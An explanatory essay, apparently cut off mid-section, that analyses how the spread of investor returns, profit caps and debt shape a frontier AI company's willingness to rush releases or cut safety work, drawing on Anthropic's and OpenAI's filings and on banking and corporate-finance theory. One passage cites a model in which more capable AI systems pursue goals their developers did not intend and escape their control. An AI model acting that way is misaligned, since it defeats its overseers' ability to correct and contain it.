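# How the spread of investor returns affects a frontier AI company's appetite for risk

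## What investors in a frontier AI company stand to gain or lose

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have relied on outside investors because building and running these models cost far more than either company earned in its early years. Those investors may make a very large return or lose everything they put in. Investors in an ordinary company, such as a supermarket chain, mostly expect something in between.

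Some people argue that the first pattern makes a company more careful, since a reckless decision could destroy an enormous prize. But people who buy long shots might just as easily tolerate more of them. Either way, the sums are very large. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and OpenAI raised money that month at a reported $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

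### Measuring the spread

A payoff distribution is the set of possible returns to an investor, with the probability of each. Its expected value is the average of those returns, weighted by their probabilities. Its variance measures how widely the returns spread around the expected value, and is the probability-weighted average of their squared distances from it. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the same spread in dollars.

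Suppose an investor has $100 to put into one of two companies. The steady company's possible values cluster near the middle of their range, while the all-or-nothing company is likely to be worth either a very large sum or nothing.

| | Steady company | All-or-nothing company |
|---|---|---|
| What the $100 may become | $80, $110 or $140 | $0 or $1,100 |
| Probabilities | 25%, 50%, 25% | 90%, 10% |
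| Expected value | $110 | $110 |
| Variance | 450 | 108,900 |
| Standard deviation | about $21 | $330 |
| Chance of losing the whole stake | none | 90% |

For the all-or-nothing company, the variance is 0.9 × (0 − 110)² + 0.1 × (1,100 − 110)² = 108,900. An investor who cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer either company. Most people also care about the spread. Risk appetite is how much risk a person or company will accept for a given expected gain.

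The all-or-nothing company also has a long upside tail, meaning a small chance of a return far above the expected value. Variance alone doesn't show whether a long tail is on the side of gain or loss, because squaring the distances from the expected value removes their direction. A bet with a 90% chance of gaining $220 and a 10% chance of losing $880 again has an expected value of $110 and a variance of 108,900, but its long tail is on the side of loss.

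### Why the returns to frontier AI are so spread out

OpenAI's website used to warn investors that they "could lose their capital contribution and not see any return," as heise online's *Investments are donations* reported. OpenAI advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", a phrase that also appeared in its investor agreements, according to the economics publication ProMarket.

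OpenAI warned investors that they could lose money even if the company did well, because its mission came before profit and it was free to reinvest all its cash and pay them nothing. It added that nobody could easily know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), so even the best outcome for the company might be worth little to its owners. OpenAI wrote the warning for an earlier legal structure, which also capped investors' profits. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its shareholders now hold conventional stock and share proportionally in any rise in the company's value. This makes it less likely than before that the company will do well and its investors will get nothing.

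Anthropic used more conventional language in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its warning that buying the stock "involves a high degree of risk". Almost every American prospectus includes that warning, so investors learn very little from it. Anthropic comes closer to OpenAI's warning on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where it says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI.

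The spread of returns is so wide partly because the spending comes before the profits. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to audited accounts made public through the journalist Ed Zitron and summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion that year, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*.

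Anthropic's financial position then changed quickly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of its financing instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long review of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company profitable and puts its cash on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic is now some distance from worthless, so "all-or-nothing" describes it less well than it would have a few years earlier.

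The money Anthropic has promised to spend could still ruin it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the lower figure equals about eleven years of revenue at that rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, but Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

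Fixed costs of this kind widen the spread of profits. Suppose a company must pay $100 billion a year for computing and has no other costs. With revenue of $150 billion, it makes a profit of $50 billion. If revenue is 40% higher, profit rises to $110 billion, and if revenue is 40% lower, the company loses $10 billion. A 40% change in revenue in either direction therefore changes the owners' profit by 120%.

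Rivals can also displace a leading company very quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue at the time of its filing came from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A pharmaceutical company can live off a drug patent for years, but a model's earning life seems much shorter. The ranking of the companies has been unstable as well. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Within days, Axios cautioned in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that the lead "could be fleeting", and by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic did struggle against OpenAI in the third quarter.

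Frontier AI companies hope to sell work itself, which is a vastly bigger market than the tools that ordinary software companies sell to workers. Anthropic told investors that it expects AI to transform every sector of the economy, with a greater impact than industrialization or electricity, in a passage that ABC News also quotes. A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely either extreme is, because a company selling shares has good reason to promote its prospects and its lawyers have good reason to list whatever might go wrong. The share price is somewhat better evidence, since buyers put their own money behind it. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they were paying about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. That price is hard to justify unless buyers see a real chance that the company will become many times larger.

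### What the different investors hold

A share is a claim on whatever remains after a company has paid everyone else. Each share receives a portion of any profits the company pays out, and part of the price if a buyer takes over the company. This claim has no maximum and no guaranteed minimum. Shares usually carry votes as well, but a company can issue shares without them. Anthropic's Class N shares, which mostly belong to its business partners, have the same financial rights as its ordinary Class A shares but no vote.

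Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who puts $100 into a company that goes on to do a billion dollars' worth of damage loses $100. Courts can take the company's assets to compensate the victims, but they normally cannot take the shareholders' personal assets. So buying a share cannot give anyone the bet described earlier, with its 10% chance of losing $880. If a company's activities do carry a risk of losses far larger than the amount invested, people outside the company bear most of that risk. Insurance could in principle cover those losses, but Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

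A loan entitles the lender to fixed payments, which come before shareholders get anything. Suppose a company's only debt is $60 million. If the company turns out to be worth $100 million, the lender receives $60 million and the shareholders keep $40 million. At $1 billion, the lender still receives $60 million and the shareholders keep $940 million. At $20 million, the lender takes all of it and the shareholders get nothing. A lender therefore has little to gain from a wider spread and a good deal to lose. Suppliers with long computing contracts are in a similar position, since they too expect a set payment however well the company does. Mills notes that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and force Anthropic to repay debts early.

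Venture funds, which supply much of the early money for technology companies, depend on a few large winners. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty start-ups. Twelve fail completely, seven return $15 million each, and one returns $500 million. The fund has tripled its money, from $200 million to $605 million, although most of its companies failed. Without the one winner, it would have lost nearly half. Such a fund can tolerate the failure of any one company more easily than a founder, whose whole fortune may be in that company. An investor's possible returns also depend on the entry price. Whoever bought into Anthropic at $1.5 trillion needs it to reach $15 trillion, ignoring new share issues, to make ten times their money. The earliest backers passed that multiple long ago, so people who own identical shares may have faced very different payoff distributions when they bought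 them.

### Three kinds of risky decision

People call a company "risk-taking" for largely unrelated decisions, and this causes a lot of confusion about AI companies.

Some of the decisions are financial bets, the main example being the purchase of computing power years ahead. A company can buy too much and pay for idle machines, or buy too little and have to turn customers away. Anthropic says it has already bought too little. If the bet fails, the loss falls mainly on shareholders, lenders and suppliers, who agreed to deal with the company and could set terms that reflected the risk. The worst case is ruin, which wipes out the company's value for its owners.

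A frontier AI company must decide when to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Delay is expensive for a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. But a premature release can hurt outsiders, people who neither own the company nor trade with it. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. The company may never have to pay for damage of that sort.

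Cuts to safety work are harder to see from outside. A company can shorten its testing, give its safety researchers less computing power, or let its monitoring fall behind the systems it covers. Each saves money or time immediately, while any resulting harm may come much later or never, and no customer will notice the cut when it happens. A company can also let safety work fall behind without cutting it, by speeding up everything else. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

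In practice the three are connected. A company with enormous computing bills has a stronger reason to release its next model on schedule, so a financial bet made one year can influence a release decision the next. Still, a company that is bold in one may not be bold in another. It might borrow heavily to build data centers but be slow and selective about what it releases, or hold plenty of cash but test its models badly.

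Investors and the public can also be harmed separately. A failed data center deal may ruin the owners and hurt hardly anyone else, while a model that helps a criminal may do great damage to strangers and barely move the share price. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company wrote so much about dangers to its shareholders and so little about dangers to everyone else. This partly reflects the purpose of a prospectus, which covers harm to outsiders insofar as it might hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. An investor who looks only for risks to the company will see some of the damage a bad decision could do, but perhaps not the largest part.

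A decision is reckless if its expected losses, including harm to outsiders, exceed its expected gains. An investor may have strong reasons to fear some reckless decisions but no financial reason to fear others. Frontier AI companies clearly make large financial bets, but it is an open question whether a wider spread of possible returns makes such a company more or less willing to release a dangerous model or cut its safety work.

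## The argument worked through for a single company

The case for expecting caution rests on the idea that people with a lot to lose take more care not to lose it. The following is a rough reconstruction of that argument for a frontier AI company, not a quotation from any particular author.

1. Investors in a frontier AI company may end up owning part of an enormous prize, although they may well end up with nothing.
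2. A hasty decision, such as releasing a model before testing it properly, adds to the chance of ruin, and ruin would destroy the prize.
3. The company's gain from haste is small compared with the prize.
4. Investors in an ordinary company have no such prize, so the same decision would put less at risk.
5. Companies do what is best for their investors financially.
6. Therefore an all-or-nothing company will turn down hasty decisions that a steady company would accept.

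Someone could accept all five premises and still doubt the conclusion, because investors own only a chance at a large payoff. A 10% chance of $1 trillion has the same expected value as a certain $100 billion, and it isn't obvious why the owner of the 10% chance should guard it more carefully. The simplest case to check is a company with one decision to make, no rivals, and investors who bear the whole loss if things go wrong. This case leaves out loans, profit caps and harm to outsiders, which all complicate the analysis.

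### When a hasty release pays

Let E be the company's expected value if it waits and tests its new model properly. If it releases the model hastily instead, there is a chance q that the release ruins the company and leaves its shares worthless. If that doesn't happen, haste adds a gain g to whatever the company would have been worth anyway. The expected value after a hasty release is therefore

(1 − q) × (E + g)

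A risk-neutral investor, meaning one who cares only about expected value, wants the hasty release if this is more than E. That is the same as saying

(1 − q) × g > q × E

with the expected gain on the left and the expected loss on the right. Dividing both sides by 1 − q gives the gain that haste has to beat:

g > qE / (1 − q)

For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, the numbers look like this.

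| Chance of ruin | Gain needed, as a share of E | Gain needed if E is $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | $1.5 billion |
| 1% | 1.01% | $15.2 billion |
| 10% | 11.1% | $167 billion |
| 50% | 100% | $1.5 trillion |

If the market price is a fair measure of E, a release with a 1% chance of ruining Anthropic would have to add almost three months' revenue to its value before investors should want it. That is a strong reason for care, but it weakens quickly as the chance of ruin gets smaller, and nobody can measure that chance very precisely. An investor who believes it is 0.1% when it is really 1% will welcome a release that adds $5 billion, and will lose about $10 billion on average.

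The rule closely resembles one in the economics of banking. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that chooses each period between a prudent investment and a gamble. If the gamble fails, the bank can't repay its depositors and the regulator closes it. The bank then loses its franchise value, the value of the future profits it would have made by staying open. Under the paper's "no-gambling condition", the bank stays prudent as long as the extra profit it expects from gambling for one period is no more than the chance of failure times the franchise value. This is the same comparison of (1 − q)g with qE.

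Suppose a bank expects to earn 10 a year from prudent investment and values money a year away at 90% of money today. Its profits are worth 100 in total, of which 90 lies in the future. If gambling has a one in ten chance of wiping out those future profits, the expected loss is 9, so the bank will gamble only if doing so raises this year's expected profit from 10 to more than 19. A less patient bank, which values next year's money at only half, has future profits worth 10, so it will gamble for anything more than an extra 1.

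The banks that Hellmann and colleagues describe maximize their expected discounted profits, so the condition depends only on the average of future profits, not their spread. Their model also allows the choice to be repeated, which suits a company that releases several models a year. If each release carries a 1% chance of ruin, ten releases carry a 9.6% chance in total.

### Two companies with the same expected value

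Two hypothetical companies are each worth 100 on average. The steady company is certain to be worth 100, while the all-or-nothing company has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Each could rush a model release, which would add 8 to its value but carry a 10% chance of ruin.

| | Steady company | All-or-nothing company |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it waits | 100 for certain | 1,000 with a 10% chance, otherwise 0 |
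| Expected value if it waits | 100 | 100 |
| Value after a hasty release | 108 with a 90% chance, otherwise 0 | 1,008 with a 9% chance, 8 with an 81% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Expected value after a hasty release | 97.2 | 97.2 |

The spread of returns alone doesn't change the decision of risk-neutral investors. They refuse the release in both companies, and accepting it would lose them the same amount on average. In either company, they would need a gain of more than 11.1 to accept. The all-or-nothing company has far more to lose in the one case in ten where it wins, but it has nothing to lose in the other nine, and the two effects cancel.

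### A bigger prize

Now suppose the all-or-nothing company's prize is 2,000 and its chance of winning is still 10%. Its expected value doubles to 200, and the gain it needs before it will take a 10% chance of ruin doubles from 11.1 to 22.2. This company really is more careful, but the larger prize has raised both its expected value and the spread of its returns. We need a few more cases to tell which of the two made it more careful.

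| What the company may be worth | Expected value | Standard deviation | Gain needed for a 10% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 10% chance of 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 11.1 |
| 5% chance of 2,000 | 100 | 436 | 11.1 |
| 10% chance of 2,000 | 200 | 600 | 22.2 |
| 200 for certain | 200 | 0 | 22.2 |

The required gain depends on the expected value, not the standard deviation. If the prize doubles and the chance of winning it halves, the spread of returns widens, but investors have exactly as much reason to be careful as before. A supermarket chain certain to be worth $1.5 trillion would have as much to lose from a reckless decision as an AI company whose uncertain future is worth $1.5 trillion on average. Frontier AI companies may well be more careful than most businesses because they have more to lose, but only because they are worth more.

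Even the larger expected value affects the decision only if the gain from haste doesn't grow in proportion. In the example, haste adds 8 whatever the company is worth. If it added 12% instead, a company worth 100 would gain 12, more than the 11.1 it needs, and a company worth 200 would gain 24, more than the 22.2 it needs, so both would accept. If haste added 8%, both would refuse, so in neither case does the company's value change the decision.

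*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies building AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In one version, the companies choose a single speed together, as if they were one company. Their joint payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by a discount for the time they take and by the total value at stake. The size of the stake therefore doesn't affect the speed they choose. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, doubling the stake from $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion doubles the value of arriving a month sooner, from $3.75 billion to $7.5 billion, but it also doubles the expected loss from a catastrophe. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the companies choose to go slowly however large or small the stake is, because at full speed one more month of delay protects far more than 0.25% of the stake.

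Some of the gains from rushing are probably fixed, while others grow with the company's eventual value. Skipping a month of testing saves roughly the same staff time and computing power whether the company will be worth $100 billion or $10 trillion, but a head start over competitors is worth more in a bigger market. So as a company's potential value grows, it should become less inclined to cut safety work to save money, while its temptation to release early should fall much less.

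### When ruin strikes the likely winners

The spread can matter even to a risk-neutral investor if the chance of ruin depends on how well the company would otherwise have done. The example assumed that a hasty release is equally likely to ruin the company whether it was heading for 1,000 or for nothing. The expected loss is the chance of ruin multiplied by what the company would otherwise have been worth, on average, in the cases where it is ruined. That average may differ from the average across all cases.

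Suppose the release would ruin the all-or-nothing company in exactly the 10% of cases where it would otherwise have won. Investors then lose the entire prize and keep only a 90% chance of 8, so the company's expected value falls from 100 to 7.2. If the release instead causes ruin only in cases where the company would have failed anyway, investors lose nothing they would otherwise have had, the expected value rises to 107.2, and they accept the release. The steady company is worth 100 in every case, so it doesn't matter to its investors which cases end in ruin.

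Gan assumes that danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape their control. If the most capable model also wins the market, ruin will tend to happen to companies that were about to win. Investors in an all-or-nothing company would then have more to fear from ruin than investors in a steady company with the same expected value. But a losing company may have less money for testing and so have more accidents. Capability probably matters more for loss of control over a model, and lack of money for more ordinary failures such as a leak of customer data. The link between capability and ruin is the best argument that a wide spread makes risk-neutral investors careful, but it needs a premise about when ruin happens, which the original argument doesn't include.

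### How bad news changes the decision

So far the company has made its decision without knowing whether it will win. Suppose the all-or-nothing company learns that its shares will be worth nothing if it waits. If it releases hastily, they have a 90% chance of being worth 8, which is 7.2 on average. The company refused the release when it was worth 100 but now accepts it, although the release is just as dangerous.

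Much milder bad news can also make investors prefer haste. With a gain of 8 and a 10% chance of ruin, they prefer it whenever the company's expected value is below 72. A company with a 10% chance of winning 1,000 falls below that level once its chance drops under 7.2%, which a single disappointing model might cause.

The same threshold applies to the steady company, but it rarely gets news that cuts its value by more than a quarter. An all-or-nothing company is almost bound to get big news eventually, since it will end up worth either 1,000 or nothing. If it finds out which before it decides on the release, there is a 10% chance that it is worth 1,000 and needs a gain of 111 to take the risk, and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing and accepts any gain. Beforehand, investors would value the company at 106.5 instead of 100, because it can now take the risk when they have nothing to lose.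 In practice news arrives gradually, so such a company should grow more careful as it pulls ahead and less careful as it falls behind.

Economists call it gambling for resurrection when the owners of a failing company take risks that are unlikely to succeed because they have little left to lose. How often failing companies do this is an empirical question. Anthropic was far from failing when it filed to go public, but because of its computing commitments, a collapse in demand could bring it much closer.

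Start-up founders know a version of the same idea. Graham (2015), a co-founder of the start-up funder Y Combinator, calls a company "default alive" if it would become profitable on the money it has left, assuming constant expenses and its recent rate of revenue growth, and "default dead" otherwise. A common start-up rule based on this distinction is that default-dead companies should take high-variance bets, while default-alive companies should avoid staking much of their value on such bets, even when the bets would make money on average.

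According to a well-known story, Frederick Smith, the founder of FedEx, once took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill. Most blackjack players lose money on average. But $5,000 couldn't keep the planes flying, so he had little to lose by betting it.

The advice for failing companies follows directly from the decision rule, because almost any gain is enough when E is close to zero, but the advice for secure companies does not. Suppose a company worth 100 can take a bet that leaves it worth either 250 or nothing, with equal chances. The bet's expected value is 125, so a risk-neutral investor would take it. An investor who refuses must care about more than expected value.

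Graham thinks founders and venture funds differ in this way. "Kill-or-cure strategies" suit the funds, while a founder wants above all to survive. If twenty companies each take the bet just described and their results are independent, a fund that owns all twenty has about a 13% chance of ending up with less than it started with, while each founder has a 50% chance of losing everything. Graham suspects funds favor these strategies too much even by their own standards, because they never find out how many of the companies that died from overspending would otherwise have done well.

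### Investors who dislike risk

Most people are risk-averse about sums that would change their lives. An extra $1 million matters much more to someone with nothing than to someone who already has $1 billion. We can represent this in a simple way by scoring each outcome as the square root of the money the investor ends up with. An investor with 100 scores 10 and one with 400 scores 20, so four times the money is only twice as good. The investor chooses the option with the highest average score.

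It would be natural to expect risk-averse investors in the all-or-nothing company to be especially careful. But consider the hasty release again, with its gain of 8 and its 10% chance of ruin. For an investor whose whole fortune is in the steady company, waiting gives a score of 10 and the release gives 0.9 × √108, or 9.35. The investor refuses. For an investor whose whole fortune is in the all-or-nothing company, waiting gives 0.1 × √1,000, or 3.16. The release gives

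0.9 × (0.1 × √1,008 + 0.9 × √8) = 5.15

and the investor accepts. The risk of ruin lowers this investor's average score by only 0.32, because the company was probably going to be worthless anyway. The 8 is almost irrelevant if the company wins, but if the company fails it is all the investor has, and it raises the average score by 2.29. The release works as a kind of insurance against the company's failure.

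The result depends on how much money the investor has elsewhere. With another 100 in the bank, the investor in the all-or-nothing company still accepts the small sure gain, because it raises the score from 12.32 to 12.41. With another 1,000, the investor refuses it, because it lowers the score from 32.93 to 32.91. Someone with a large and varied portfolio behaves almost like a risk-neutral investor. Founders and employees, who often have most of their wealth in one company, are most likely to want the small sure gain.

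The result also depends on when the gain arrives. Suppose haste gives the company a head start that is worth 8 if it wins and nothing if it fails. The average score then falls from 3.16 to 2.86, and the investor refuses. The investor would accept only if haste added about 235 to the winning company's value. With a 10% chance of winning, that is 23.5 on average, the same gain that a square-root investor in the steady company would need. When the gain arrives only with success, the spread again makes no difference, and both investors are more careful than a risk-neutral investor, who would need an average gain of 11.1.

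The version in which the gain depends on success seems more accurate for a frontier AI company. These companies spend most of the money from a successful release on computing and the next model, and pay little of it to shareholders. If such a company later failed, lenders and suppliers would be paid first from whatever remained. A shareholder could still profit from haste by selling at a high price before the failure, so the insurance effect doesn't disappear completely.

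In a well-known theoretical result, uncertainty does make people more careful. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, studied people who already face an unavoidable risk that brings no gain on average. They identified a condition, risk vulnerability, under which this background risk makes a risk-averse person more averse to any independent risk. Square-root preferences, which score each outcome by its square root, meet the condition. Suppose someone with a certain 100 can take a bet with equal chances of winning 17 and losing 15. The bet raises their average score from 10 to 10.02, so they take it. Now suppose that instead of a certain 100, they have equal chances of 20 and 180, which still averages 100. The same bet lowers their average score from 8.94 to 8.80, so they turn it down.

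Gollier and Pratt's result is the best theoretical support for the idea that variance itself makes people careful, but it doesn't fit the hasty release. In their result, the new risk is independent of the old one and adds to it, so a losing bet costs 15 whether the person is otherwise rich or poor. Ruin from a hasty release, however, costs the owners of the all-or-nothing company 1,000 if the company was going to win and nothing if it was going to fail. The result might still apply to an AI company deciding whether to spend a fixed sum on some unrelated venture.

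Managers may also become more careful when much of their wealth is in one firm. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking* (Billings, 2019) cites several theoretical papers in which managers who accumulate stock options become more risk-averse as more of their wealth depends on the company. As of 2019, very little research had tested this prediction directly. The prediction is also about how much of a manager's wealth is in the company, which can be high even at a company with steady returns.

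### The premises that the argument needs

A wide spread of returns is not among them. A version of the argument that works for a single company would need these premises instead:

1. The company has a very high expected value, so its chance of winning the prize matters as much as the prize's size.
2. The gain from haste does not grow in proportion to that value.
3. Haste brings a real chance of ruin, and investors have a fair idea of how large it is.
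4. The company has not already had news bad enough to leave its owners with little to lose.
5. Investors either care mainly about expected value or would receive the gain from haste only if the company succeeded.
6. The people running the company act in its investors' financial interests.

An all-or-nothing company can meet all of these requirements, and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion easily meets the one for high expected value. But an all-or-nothing company has a harder time avoiding very bad news than a steady company of the same value. Its reason for caution is strongest while it is doing well and may disappear when it starts to lose.

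Because of the premise about ruin, the argument also applies only to decisions that could destroy the company. If a release carries no risk of ruin, both q and the required gain are zero. Investors who care only about the company's value will then accept the release for any profit, even if it greatly harms other people.

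## What changes when profits are capped or losses fall on others

The owners in the single-company examples received everything the company was worth and bore the whole loss if it failed. Real investors' claims are rarely that simple. Loans and limited liability change what shareholders can lose, and for more than six years OpenAI also limited what its investors could gain. If a company is worth V, owes D to lenders and may pay its shareholders at most C, the shareholders receive V − D, but never less than zero or more than C. The lower and upper limits can both change which risks shareholders want the company to take.

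### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it wanted to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, more than it could raise in donations, so it set up a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. It offered the company's first outside investors a return of up to 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected later investors to get lower caps as the company made progress.

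The legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, finds two purposes in OpenAI's statements about its profit cap: to spread the wealth if the company succeeded, and to encourage investors and employees to develop AI in a way that "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability". In Weiss's reading, the second purpose assumes that most people will give up only so much profit to protect others, so capping their profit reduces the temptation to put it first. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, suggests that the cap was also meant to attract investors who shared OpenAI's long-term aims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, listed the cap among the company's safeguards in 2023 testimony to Congress, according to *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees.

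Two years after that testimony, Altman told employees in a letter that OpenAI would move to ordinary stock. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he also wanted better access to capital. A newsletter article, Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, disputes his first reason. If competition meant that no company would ever earn enough to reach the caps, investors would have had no reason to mind them, but by most accounts they did. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI removing the cap within two years.

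Some early investors may already have been close to the limit. A reader commenting on the same article noted that anyone who bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would reach 100 times their money at $300 billion, its valuation in early 2025, if no new shares had diluted their stake. The reader also quoted a 2023 report in The Economist that a rule change would let the cap rise over time. So the cap was loosening before OpenAI abolished it, which suggests that a company can't easily keep a cap once it starts to cost investors money.

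OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the caps were gone. Not For Private Gain's second letter had warned that this would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. According to OpenAI, the Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price rises beyond that, the more shares it gets. Other investors would therefore keep a smaller part of any gains above roughly $5 trillion, again ignoring new shares. This limits their returns much less than a cap would.

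### Would a capped owner resist safety work?

Weiss doubts that caps make companies safer. Like a lender, a capped owner has little to gain from a wider spread of returns. Weiss therefore expects capped owners to oppose spending that lowers the company's value today in the hope of raising it later, and safety work is often that kind of spending.

He gives the example of a start-up with an expected value of $100 million and two equal owners, one of whose returns are capped. Its managers propose a safety feature that would also benefit the public. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, for instance by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. On average, the company gains $5 million. The uncapped owner's half rises from $50 million to an average of $52.5 million, so that owner supports the feature,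 but whether the capped owner does too depends on the cap.

| Cap on the owner's payout | Payout if the company is worth $90 million | Payout if it is worth $120 million | Average payout | Change from having no feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | none |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | +$2.5 million |

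The $500 million cap is too high to affect the decision. With the $5 million cap, the owner has no financial interest in the decision, so even slight concern for other people would lead them to support the feature. With the $50 million cap, the owner shares the loss but not the gain. If both owners can veto safety decisions, as Weiss assumes, that owner will block a feature that is good for the company and the public, unless they care enough about the public to accept the loss.

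The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on which choice is the gamble. In the example, the company is worth $100 million if it does nothing, and the safety feature makes its value uncertain. Suppose instead that the company is worth $100 million if it finishes testing its product, and either $120 million or $90 million, with equal chances, if it releases early. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the owner with the $50 million cap now blocks the early release, and the uncapped owner wants it. Weiss shows that owners near their cap dislike a wider spread of outcomes, whether it comes from safety work or from releasing too early.

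His example also leaves out the possibility of ruin. Suppose the early release has a 10% chance of destroying the company and otherwise raises its value to $120 million.

| Cap on the owner's payout | Payout if the company waits | Average payout after an early release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $4.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | −$5 million |
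| $500 million | $50 million | $54 million | +$4 million |

Owners under either of the two lower caps now favor caution. Even the owner who can receive only $5 million benefits from keeping the company alive, but gains nothing if it becomes worth more. That owner would also support safety spending that an uncapped owner finds too expensive. If the company faces a 10% chance of ruin and could remove it for $12 million, doing so would lower an uncapped half-owner's average payout from $45 million to $44 million, but raise the payout of an owner with a $5 million cap from $4.5 million to $5 million.

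A low cap leaves the owner with little at stake. An owner who loses only $500,000 on average from an early release will support it for any side benefit worth more than that, such as a supply contract with the company or early access to its technology. Weiss considers this a separate flaw in profit caps, since many of the largest investors in AI companies have strategic aims.

His objection is strongest for safety work that is a gamble, such as a long research program that may produce nothing. It is weaker for ordinary testing, which usually narrows the range of things that can go wrong. Most of the safety decisions described so far, such as whether to delay a release or shorten an evaluation, are closer to ordinary testing.

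### Why debt can make shareholders want more risk

Limited liability has roughly the opposite effect from a cap. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling imagined an owner who borrows money and then chooses between two investments with the same expected value. The owner prefers the one with the wider spread of outcomes, because the owner keeps everything above the agreed loan payment if it does well, while the lender bears part of the loss if it does badly. Economists use the term risk-shifting for taking gambles whose gains go to shareholders and whose losses fall on lenders or others.

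Suppose a company owes 50 and will be worth 40 if it carries on as it is. Its shares are worthless, because the lender will take all 40. The company could instead try something with a 5% chance of making it worth 500 and a 95% chance of leaving it with nothing. This would reduce the company's expected value from 40 to 25. But the shareholders, who currently have nothing, would get a 5% chance of 450, which is worth 22.5 on average. The lender's expected payment would fall from 40 to 2.5.

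Two years earlier, the economist Robert Merton had described the same relationship in terms of options in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974). A call option is the right to buy something at a set price, and its holder can let it lapse if the thing is worth less than that price. Shareholders of an indebted company are in the same position, because they can either keep the company by paying off its debt or leave it to the lenders. When the debt falls due, their shares are worth the company's value minus its debt (V − D) or zero, whichever is larger. An option becomes more valuable when the price of the underlying asset becomes more volatile, because the holder gains from a high price and loses nothing further from a very low one.

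This effect can be large. The steady company is worth 100 for certain, and the all-or-nothing company has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000. If each owes 50, the steady company's shares are worth 50 and the all-or-nothing company's are worth 95 (a 10% chance of 950). A steady company that borrowed 50 and then became all-or-nothing would shift 45 in value from its lender to its shareholders, without raising the company's expected value above 100.

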